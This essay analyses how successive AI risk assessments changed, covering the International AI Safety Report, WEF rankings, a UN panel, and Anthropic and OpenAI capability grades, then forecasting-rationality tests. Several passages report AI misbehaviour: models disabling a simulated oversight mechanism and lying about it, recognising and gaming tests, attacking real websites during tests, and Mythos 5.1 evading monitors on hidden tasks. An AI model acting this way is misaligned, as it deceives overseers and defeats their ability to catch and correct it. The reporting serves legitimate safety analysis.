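The assessed risk of losing control of AI didn't rise, at least for the systems that existed when each edition came out. In May 2024 the writers described broad agreement that current AI posed no significant risk of this kind, and in February 2026 they still thought existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for it. Experts disagreed about future systems both times. Some considered a loss of control implausible, and others thought it likely enough to deserve serious attention.

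The evidence changed a good deal while this conclusion stayed the same. Models had become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in the tests. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. The length of task that AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, although they still consistently failed at longer tasks. This change should be coded as more capable systems without a changed conclusion.

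The definition also became stricter, which makes it easier to conclude that the risk has stayed level. The 2024 interim report covered futures in which society can no longer "meaningfully constrain" some AI agents. The 2026 definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The 2026 section sets aside gradual loss of control through over-reliance on AI, which the interim report had treated as one of the causes. To find out whether the risk stayed level, someone would have to apply the 2024 definition to the 2026 evidence.

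The conclusion that current systems lack a capability may be the same as in 2024, but it is now less certain, which is another reason not to be too reassured. It relies on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### Labour markets, manipulation and everyday failures

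New evidence on labour markets did not make the overall conclusion clearly worse. The interim report cited an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The 2026 report repeats both figures, so a coder shouldn't count them as new.

The new evidence is mixed. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Several others found that since late 2022, employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations but held steady or grown among older workers in the same jobs. The evidence of harm has therefore grown for early-career workers but not for the workforce as a whole, a difference that a single code for "labour markets" would hide.

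The reports changed which kinds of manipulation they emphasized. The 2024 report mainly discussed mass disinformation and its effects on politics. By 2026 researchers had turned to subtler problems, such as chatbots that flatter their users or exploit their emotions. The new passages about lonely users of AI companions broaden the coverage but don't show whether the danger from disinformation grew. The 2026 report's assessment of disinformation was fairly calm. It found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI was widespread, and it cited an estimate that AI had generated only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

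According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, and many kinds of failure, such as making up facts, had become less likely. A coder would record this as a fall in the chance of failure per use.

Total harm could still have risen, because far more people were using AI. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 200 million to 700 million in a year. Even if failures per user had halved over that year, total failures would have risen by 75% (3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75). AI agents could add to the harm because they act on their own, which gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes.

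### Places in a ranking

The World Economic Forum surveys leaders and experts each year for its Global Risks Report, which ranks global risks by severity over the next two years and the next ten. In the *Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026), adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten. Misinformation and disinformation ranked 2nd over two years and, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026*, 4th over ten.

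AI ranked 30th among short-term risks and 5th among long-term risks in the same edition. However, *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, an article on the Australian news site The Nightly, described AI as having moved from 30th among short-term risks "as of last year" to 5th among long-term risks in the latest rankings. The difference suggests that respondents expect AI to be a bigger problem, compared with other risks, in ten years than in two. It doesn't show whether anyone became more worried about AI between editions.

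Even a real climb between editions would be hard to interpret, because a risk can only gain a place if another loses one. On the 2026 two-year list, economic downturn and inflation each rose eight places, and the bursting of an asset bubble rose seven. If the list contained the same risks as the year before, the others must have fallen a combined 23 places, however serious respondents thought they were. Most environmental risks did move down that list.

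The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that environmental risks still hold the top three places on the ten-year list. The example below starts from the actual order of the top five, but the severity scores and the next edition are invented.

| Risk over ten years | Score in 2026 | Place | Score in next edition | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 5.6 | 1 | 4.8 | 3 |
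| Biodiversity loss | 5.4 | 2 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Critical change to earth systems | 5.3 | 3 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5.1 | 4 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 5.0 | 5 | 4.9 | 2 |

AI rose from 5th to 2nd even though respondents rated it slightly less severe than before, because their concern about the environment fell much more. Misinformation reached first place in the same way. An upward revision would appear in the scores, because ranks only show how a risk compares with the others.

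The World Economic Forum's ranking for the current year has another problem. The survey asks respondents to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, so someone who is very worried about AI but slightly more worried about war adds nothing to AI's share. In the 2026 edition, 18% of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, which means using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons, and 14% chose armed conflict between states. Most other risks drew 2% or less, so a few people changing their answers could move one of them several places.

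### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has started its own series of reports through its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region of the world. The panel released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. When it announced the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, but it gave no probability or grade for any harm.

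Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in the announcement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. His statement is about guarantees for more capable systems, while the 2024 finding of "no significant loss of control risk" was about systems that existed at the time, so the two are not directly comparable, even though the newer one sounds far graver. The interim report had already concluded in May 2024 that no known method gave strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI.

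The UN statement therefore starts a new series, and the 2027 report will be the first chance to look for a revision. If the panel and the International AI Safety Report then both describe a greater danger, they won't count as two fully independent assessments, because Bengio has a leading role in both.

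## Reading developers' successive risk reports

The international reports describe AI systems in general, but developers also grade their own models one at a time, against thresholds they wrote themselves. A higher grade can oblige a company to add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised some of their grades since 2025. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic's wording for three of its four catastrophic risks changed from "very low" to "low", although the company didn't report that any model had crossed a new threshold.

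### How a company grades a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Each describes something an AI system might be able to do:

- Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic calls this CB-1)
- Help better-resourced groups to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 (CB-2)
- Secretly sabotage an organisation that relies on it, in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
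- Replace top research teams or greatly speed up their work, in AI or another sensitive field

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how the grading works. The two are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Testers examine several versions saved during training, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. They run automated tests, and specialists use the model to develop attack scenarios, then score how much it helped. Anthropic decides whether the model crosses each threshold, then considers safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and describes the remaining risk in words.

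A threshold decision depends mostly on capability, so it is close to a rating of inherent risk, while the final wording, such as "very low", describes residual risk.

Successive reports also rate different things. A system card covers one new model, while a risk report covers all of the company's models on a certain date, along with its safeguards. Some new models aren't the company's most capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its grade partly on a comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model the company had already rated. A grade that mostly carries over from an earlier model adds little evidence about whether risk is rising.

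### OpenAI's three steps

OpenAI's grades for dangerous capabilities include High and, above it, Critical. The company treated biology and chemistry as High in July 2025 and cyber security as High in February 2026. About seven months later, in September 2026, it raised cyber security to Critical with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI described the February step as a precaution, so the grade doesn't mean OpenAI had shown the model to be that capable. In August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Anyone coding these reports should count the two statements about Astra as one step that began as a precaution. The three steps concern different models, and the first concerns a different danger, so they don't show risk rising on a single scale.

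Changes at OpenAI are harder to identify than changes at Anthropic because OpenAI publishes less. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the model's system card reveals relatively little compared with Anthropic's.

### A threshold that nobody could locate

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, consisted of commitments to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for some models in May 2025, mainly because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

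Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had never been sure its models had passed the threshold and had added the safeguards as a precaution, so they aren't clear evidence that risk had risen. The models had enough knowledge of biology to pass most of the quick tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

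The same uncertainty remained in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On another test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold and kept treating it as though it did.

### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The company had found that, for the higher thresholds, it couldn't say in advance which tests would be conclusive or which safeguards would be enough. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, instead of assigning safety levels. It also began publishing risk reports every three to six months.

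In the rewrite, Anthropic stopped organising its policy around safety levels, which makes the series hard to continue. The absence of an ASL-4 after ASL-2 and ASL-3 therefore doesn't show that the risk levelled off.

The new risk reports allow one useful comparison, because Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated each of the four risks and the company revisited them in the August edition and the September system card.

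| Risk | February 2026 | August–September 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later called misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low | Observed behaviour, and a precaution |
| Automated research | Very low | Low | Tests became less useful; possible early signs of acceleration |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible | Probably what Anthropic learned about its safeguards |
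| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Threshold not crossed | The threshold's definition |

The risk rating for known weapons seems to have risen more because of safeguards than because of the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the filters had been off for eleven months of contractor chats. The lapse must therefore have begun by mid-September 2025, well before the February report. If it explains the higher rating, part of the danger already existed when Anthropic called the risk very low.

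The entry for novel weapons is the least comparable. In February the threshold was "significantly" helping a group to produce such weapons. Anthropic revised the definition in May to follow the threat more closely, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model now crosses the threshold only if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence holds back the development of new weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to the same weapon.

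One of the September tests shows why the wording matters. Biologists worked with AI specialists to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of teams with plant disease specialists from that of generalists, although the specialist teams scored slightly higher. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, which suggests that it gave significant help, the criterion in the February definition. But expert reviewers also found that the model rarely had new ideas and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Anthropic relied on such weaknesses when it decided that the model couldn't replace a leading specialist. Because the task was to defend against a crop disease, the test doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 would have crossed the old threshold. Still, a finding of "not crossed" in September is less reassuring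 than it would have been in February.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about a change that Anthropic called a clarification. It argues that the change raised the bar, so the model may have reached the old bar even though it didn't reach the new one.

### From "very low" to "low" misalignment risk

The rating for misalignment is easier to follow across the policy rewrite. Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways its developers would find unethical or clearly objectionable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk for the company's deployed models before any rule required it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and two weeks later it rated its models as a whole under the new policy. The two February reports worded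 the rating the same way, which suggests that the new policy didn't by itself change it.

| Published | What Anthropic rated | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, then all models | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
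| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All models as of 15 July | Low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The first rise came in April, but the grade stayed "very low", so the grade alone doesn't show it. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview was misaligned in some ways, and it warned that it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low.

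Several later documents used the word "higher", but it didn't mean a new rise each time. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Claude Opus 5* report that Anthropic compared both models with those released before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares it with earlier Sonnet models, which are a less capable line.

One apparent rise came from a mistake in a summary. The summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave the risk as "low", while the full assessment gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. A reader who relied on the original summary would have seen the reported risk rise in June, fall in July and rise again in August.

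Anthropic raised its risk rating in August, citing greater uncertainty after its models had misbehaved during cyber security tests. It didn't attribute the rise to a more capable model, and it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating.

The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic raised its risk rating between July and August because the danger had grown. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, summarises what Anthropic told him. The first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It released Opus 5 with a "very low" rating the next day and published the "low" rating on 14 August. The models had already behaved this way when Anthropic rated the risk "very low", so the company had learned about an existing danger.

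The incidents also cast doubt on the company's ability to notice such behaviour, and much of the argument for a low rating depends on monitoring to catch a misbehaving model. According to thezvi, models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, and three of the incidents involved attacks on real websites. Even the August review was incomplete. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic hadn't yet examined the records of another incident involving Mythos 5.

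The scope of the rating may have narrowed over the same period. The February report counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of sabotage, but according to thezvi, the August edition excluded honest mistakes. A narrower scope should lower the rating, other things being equal, so it can't explain the rise.

In September the rating stayed at "low" even though one measured capability had grown. On LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview. Against a stronger monitor that Anthropic had switched to, Mythos 5.1 went unnoticed 22% of the time when it couldn't reason before acting and 13.9% when it could. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings against the old monitor, once testers had tuned its instructions. Anthropic concluded that its oversight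 was about as hard to undermine as before. That is fair for the setting with reasoning but generous for the one without, where Mythos 5.1 did better even against the stronger monitor.

### Automated research and the problem of saturated tests

The rating for automated research rose partly because models scored so well on tests that the tests could no longer distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that this had already happened to most of the relevant tests by February. According to the review, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

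Anthropic's argument also changed. As METR describes it, Anthropic argued in February that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. In September it argued that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the company's researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". The conclusion was the same both times, but a model could be capable enough to invalidate the first argument without invalidating the second.

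By August Anthropic had also seen early signs that AI might be speeding up its research. But it hadn't found that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which it treats as the sign of a "dramatic acceleration". The company concedes that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble measuring an acceleration that had just begun.

### Levels that stayed put

Several grades didn't change in September even though the models had improved. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model for cyber security and said it was getting closer to the upper of two risk tiers, but kept it in the lower one. Models in the lower tier still need people to carry out large attacks, while those in the upper tier can run whole operations alone and invent new methods.

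OpenAI gave Astra its top cyber grade on the same day, but the two companies define their grades differently, so readers can't conclude from the grades alone that Astra is the more dangerous model. An industry-wide count of models at the "top level" would also mix two scales.

Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently across risks. When it couldn't tell from biology tests whether its models had crossed the CB-1 threshold, it acted as if they had. When the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the upper range on a test of running influence campaigns, Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people. Both decisions can be defended, but applying the same precaution to every risk would have raised the grade for influence campaigns too.

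### Why thresholds tend to move one way

A model either crosses a capability threshold or doesn't. As models improve, they eventually cross it, and later models at least as capable normally count as having crossed it too. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities partly because it had treated less capable models that way. The highest grade a company has reported will therefore rise or stay level as long as the threshold stays the same.

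Precaution strengthens this tendency. Suppose that a company releases eight equally capable models that are all below a threshold, and that each has an independent 10% chance of producing test results that can't rule it out. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

If the company then treats every later model as having crossed the threshold, its successive reports will more likely than not show a permanent rise in reported risk, even though capability never changed.

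Saturated tests have a similar effect. In early February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. As models improve, old tests become less useful, and without new ones the remaining doubt tends to push risk grades upwards.

The reported rises may still be real. OpenAI and Anthropic are building more capable models, and thresholds are meant to register that. But a series of crossings shows only that capability passed certain points, and it can't show a fall in danger. Ratings of residual risk, such as Anthropic's wording for misalignment, can fall as well as rise, so a rise in one of them is more informative than another threshold crossing.

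A company can also lower a grade, or delay a crossing, by moving the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects the developer to treat a model that looked dangerous as having crossed the threshold, even if it technically hadn't. If he is right, the grades would follow the company's overall judgement more closely than its written rules.

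### Incentives to report low and high

Developers have clear commercial reasons to report a low risk. If a model crosses a threshold, its developer may have to adopt more expensive safeguards, refuse customers and delay a release while competitors continue. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic also wrote its own thresholds and does most of the testing, so it has many chances to resolve a doubtful case in its favour.

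Reporting a high risk has advantages too. Anthropic originally hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. After the summer's incidents, another "very low" rating would have been hard to defend in public.

How much work a high grade creates also depends on which safeguards already exist. Treating another model as having CB-1 capabilities takes Anthropic fairly little work, because it built the filters in 2025, whereas crossing a new threshold could require new work. This would lead Anthropic to apply old thresholds as a precaution but demand strong proof that a model has crossed a new one, which is roughly what happened. One exception is that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology skills even though it decided the model hadn't crossed the threshold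 for novel weapons.

The August disclosures are also hard to explain as an attempt to look safe. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with several of the report's arguments, writes that Anthropic revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose. A company that discloses more will appear to have more problems, so a rise in reported risk can partly reflect greater openness.

### What outside evaluators confirmed

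METR has checked parts of Anthropic's work several times. It reviewed the 2025 pilot report and the section on automated research in February, and tested Mythos 5.1 before its release.

In that last assessment, METR had access to the model for ten working days. It set three tasks and also used information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Mythos 5.1 generally beat publicly available models and did especially well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. It remained below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, though it would probably speed up researchers noticeably.

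This supports Anthropic's view of what the model can do, but it doesn't confirm the "low" rating, because METR didn't set out to check whether the model had crossed any of the company's thresholds. METR also suspects that staff overestimated an earlier model's usefulness when they said it made them about four times as productive. That is a reason to treat staff surveys with caution, whatever the answers are.

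There seems to be no comparable outside check on the change from "very low" to "low" misalignment risk. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, gained the power to request an external review of risk reports. According to thezvi, it didn't use that power for the August edition.

### One method for successive models

A series is easier to interpret when one group tests every model the same way. Concordia AI's risk monitoring and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework reports are third-party efforts to do this for models from different developers. Developers don't control the thresholds in these series, but the testers can't account for safeguards they don't see, so the results are closer to a measure of capability than of residual risk.

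Even a single test can change between editions. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test that includes images, and the update reversed the order of two models. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and both models are far above the human experts' average of 0.22. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version, slightly higher than Opus 5's 0.55, but a reader who compared it with Opus 5's old score of 0.59 would see a slight fall in capability.

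Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, based on one by the research group Epoch AI. It recalculates every model's score whenever it adds new results, so scores are comparable only within an edition. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5. Their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and the scores follow the trend Anthropic had seen since April's Mythos Preview. The misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low" between the last two of these releases.

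## Testing whether revisions are systematic

When assessments of AI risk have changed between editions, they have mostly risen. The AI Impacts median for extinction or disempowerment went up, and Anthropic changed its wording for misalignment to indicate a higher risk. If assessors are habitually slow to recognise a danger, readers could correct for this by adjusting the latest estimate upward without waiting for the next edition. Economists have tests for whether forecasters keep revising in the same direction, but the AI series are too short for those tests to settle much. The case for a systematic lag therefore depends on arguments about how a rational person's beliefs should change, and on forecasts of AI capability, some of which can already be checked against outcomes.

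### Why the average revision should be zero

A rational assessor's probability already reflects everything they expect to learn. Someone who gives a danger 10% today but is sure they will say 15% next year already has a reason to say 15%. More exactly, a rational assessor's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

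Suppose an assessor gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. Over the next year a warning sign may appear. It has an 80% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of seeing the sign is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the assessor's new estimate:

- With the sign: 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 30.8%
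- Without the sign: 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

The weighted average is 0.26 × 30.8% + 0.74 × 2.7% = 10%, the same as before.

In this example, the estimate will fall about three times out of four, so the direction of the revision is fairly predictable. Only the average change has to be zero, and it is, because a likely fall of 7.3 points balances an unlikely rise of 20.8 points. If a danger is improbable and would give clear warnings, a good assessor should mostly report small falls, with an occasional large rise.

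The principle applies to fixed-event forecasts by the same assessor, not to ratings of current systems or fixed-horizon forecasts, which can rise predictably without anyone making a mistake.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

The economist William Nordhaus proposed testing whether revisions to a forecast are correlated with earlier revisions. They should not be if the forecast is efficient, meaning that it uses all the information available at the time. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation, so a forecaster who had just raised an estimate tended to raise it again.

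Slow adjustment produces this pattern. Suppose new evidence justifies moving from 5% to 15%, but a cautious assessor covers only half the remaining distance in each edition. The published figures would be 5%, 10%, 12.5% and 13.75%. After the first rise, anyone who knew the assessor's habits could predict the next two. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters took in news slowly.

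The test uses successive forecasts of one event instead of forecasts of many events. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Nordhaus (1985) argued that this makes the test more powerful in some circumstances. He calls these "fixed-horizon" forecasts there, but they are fixed-event forecasts in the terms used here.

Correlated revisions in a group's average don't prove that its members are slow to update, however. For example, 100 panellists might all put a danger at 10% before a new study justifies 20%. If half read the study this year and half next year, the group's mean rises to 15% and then to 20%. Each panellist revises once, as soon as they see the evidence, yet the mean rises twice and the second rise is predictable. Most published AI figures are group medians or means, so they could show this pattern even if every respondent were rational.

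### Comparing movement with certainty

Another test is whether people change their minds more than what they learn justifies. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that new information should, on average, make a rational person more certain. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

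They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability *p* and adding up the squares:

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

The test measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the assessor's probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and its reduction is its starting value minus its final value. For a rational assessor, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

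The warning-sign example shows how this works. The assessor starts at 10%, with uncertainty of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

| | Chance | New estimate | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 26% | 30.8% | 0.0431 | −0.1230 |
| No sign | 74% | 2.7% | 0.0053 | 0.0637 |
| Weighted average | | 10% | 0.0152 | 0.0152 |

The sign makes the assessor less certain, because 30.8% is closer to 50% than 10% is. Movement and reduction differ in both rows, but they are equal on average.

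In the working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who answered questions about nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' probabilities moved about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Random reporting errors can inflate movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

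Nordhaus's forecasters moved too slowly while these forecasters moved too much, possibly because people respond differently to different kinds of news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that holds for AI, assessors could overreact to a minor headline and underreact to a major advance.

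For a risk below 50%, the movement test mostly detects upward drift. A rise from 5% to 10% adds 0.0025 of movement and increases uncertainty from 0.0475 to 0.09. Movement therefore exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.0025 + 0.0425 = 0.045. Every rise that stays below 50% produces an excess, and every fall produces a shortfall. Over many revisions by a rational assessor, these should cancel out.

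The number of revisions needed is large. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for data with total movement of at least 3, which would take 1,200 rises from 5% to 10%. They also give a stricter limit for a single forecast that eventually resolves. If the forecast starts at 10%, its total movement has to exceed 1.64 before an analyst can reject rational updating with 95% confidence. An assessor would have to move the forecast between 10% and 50% eleven times to exceed that limit.

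### A steady rise can be rational

An analyst can't use this test to show that a single series of small revisions is systematic, even if they all go the same way. Augenblick and Rabin explain why with the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 5% chance of a gaffe on each of the last 14 days, his chance of winning starts at 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. It rises a little after each day without a gaffe and falls to zero if he makes one. An observer who updates perfectly therefore has about a 49% chance of revising upwards 14 times in a row.

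This example also shows that rational revisions don't have to be equally likely to go up and down. They only have to average zero, so frequent small rises can balance a rare large fall. This weakens a common calculation, which assumes that rises and falls are equally likely and so gives three rises in three revisions a one-in-eight chance, and 14 in a row a chance of one in 16,384.

Even the coin calculation gives little reason for suspicion in the AI series. The AI Impacts date for HLMI moved earlier in all three revisions, but a fair coin would produce that result one time in eight. It would take five straight moves in the expected direction to bring the chance down to about 3%.

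### What defeats the tests for AI risk

The four HLMI dates give three revisions, and so only two pairs of neighbouring revisions: −1 then −13 years, and −13 then −5 years. With two pairs, the correlation between one revision and the next must be either 1 or −1. Here it is −1, even though all three revisions were in the same direction. An observed correlation of 0.5 would need about 16 pairs, and therefore 18 editions, to reach the usual threshold for significance.

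One remedy is to pool forecasts of different events, a method that *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) develops for cases where only a few forecasts of each event are available. An analyst could combine revisions to risk estimates for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Pooling would help most if different news affected each estimate, but a single impressive AI model could raise all three at once.

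The same problem affects comparisons between separate series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and argues that their shared shift towards earlier dates for AGI strengthens the signal. They do use different procedures. But people who answer surveys and people who bet in markets read much of the same news, and both may have read the published models. If ten series had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their average would be about as informative as

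10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent series

If ten series moved independently and each was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten rising together would be one in 1,024. If they all reacted to the launch of one product, the chance would be much closer to one in two.

Changing respondents cause a different problem, because the principle concerns one person's beliefs over time. AI Impacts draws a new group of respondents for each edition, and two groups can have different averages even if everyone in them is rational. These differences act like reporting errors, making beliefs appear to move more than they did. Missing editions matter less, because if a panel reports only every second year, each revision combines two years of evidence and revisions should still average zero.

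The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids the problem of changing respondents. For its question about AI's impact by 2040, 264 people answered twice. But they all lived through the same nine months of news, so their revisions can't show how they would respond to different news.

Arrival dates raise a further difficulty because they have no fixed range. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how much a rational person's estimate can move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that an analyst can't set such a limit for an expected value, such as a date, without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. A move from 2060 to 2047 is large if the forecaster was sure to within five years, but small if they were sure only to within fifty. The IPCC's risk temperatures have the same problem.

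Finally, none of the catastrophe forecasts for 2050 or 2100 has resolved yet. The movement test can work without outcomes, but it then checks only whether an assessor's revisions are consistent. An assessor who is wrong about how AI develops could still pass by revising their forecasts consistently with that mistaken view.

### Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry

Joe Carlsmith, who has written a long report on AI risk, argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that many people should already be more worried. He describes a recurring pattern in which people who had dismissed the danger become much more concerned when a better AI model comes out. The speed of progress may have surprised some of them, but others had expected a model about that good and should have included its implications in their earlier estimates.

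He uses GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, to show how this mistake might work. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is, and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

But a distant, abstract GPT-6 isn't frightening, so the person may guess that such a model would raise their estimate only to 20%, which makes their overall estimate 18%. When the model arrives as expected, their estimate jumps to 50%, even though nothing surprising has happened to justify the increase.

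Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such systems arrive (5 / 65 ≈ 7.7%). But he expected to be far more worried than an 8% risk would justify if he were actually facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

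He also points out that a rational person can give at most a 1/*x* chance to their probability later becoming *x* times as large. For example, a researcher at 5% can think it at most 50% likely that they will ever reach 10%. If they gave it a 60% chance, those cases alone would contribute 6% to the average, which is more than 5%.

By this standard, one doubling is unremarkable, so the rise in the AI Impacts median from 5% to 10% would not be evidence of bad reasoning even if the same people had answered both times. The limit matters much more for very small probabilities. Carlsmith uses the example of a 0.00002% estimate from the AI-risk sceptic David Thorstad. Anyone who really held that view should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that their estimate will ever reach 0.2%.

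### When growing worry makes sense

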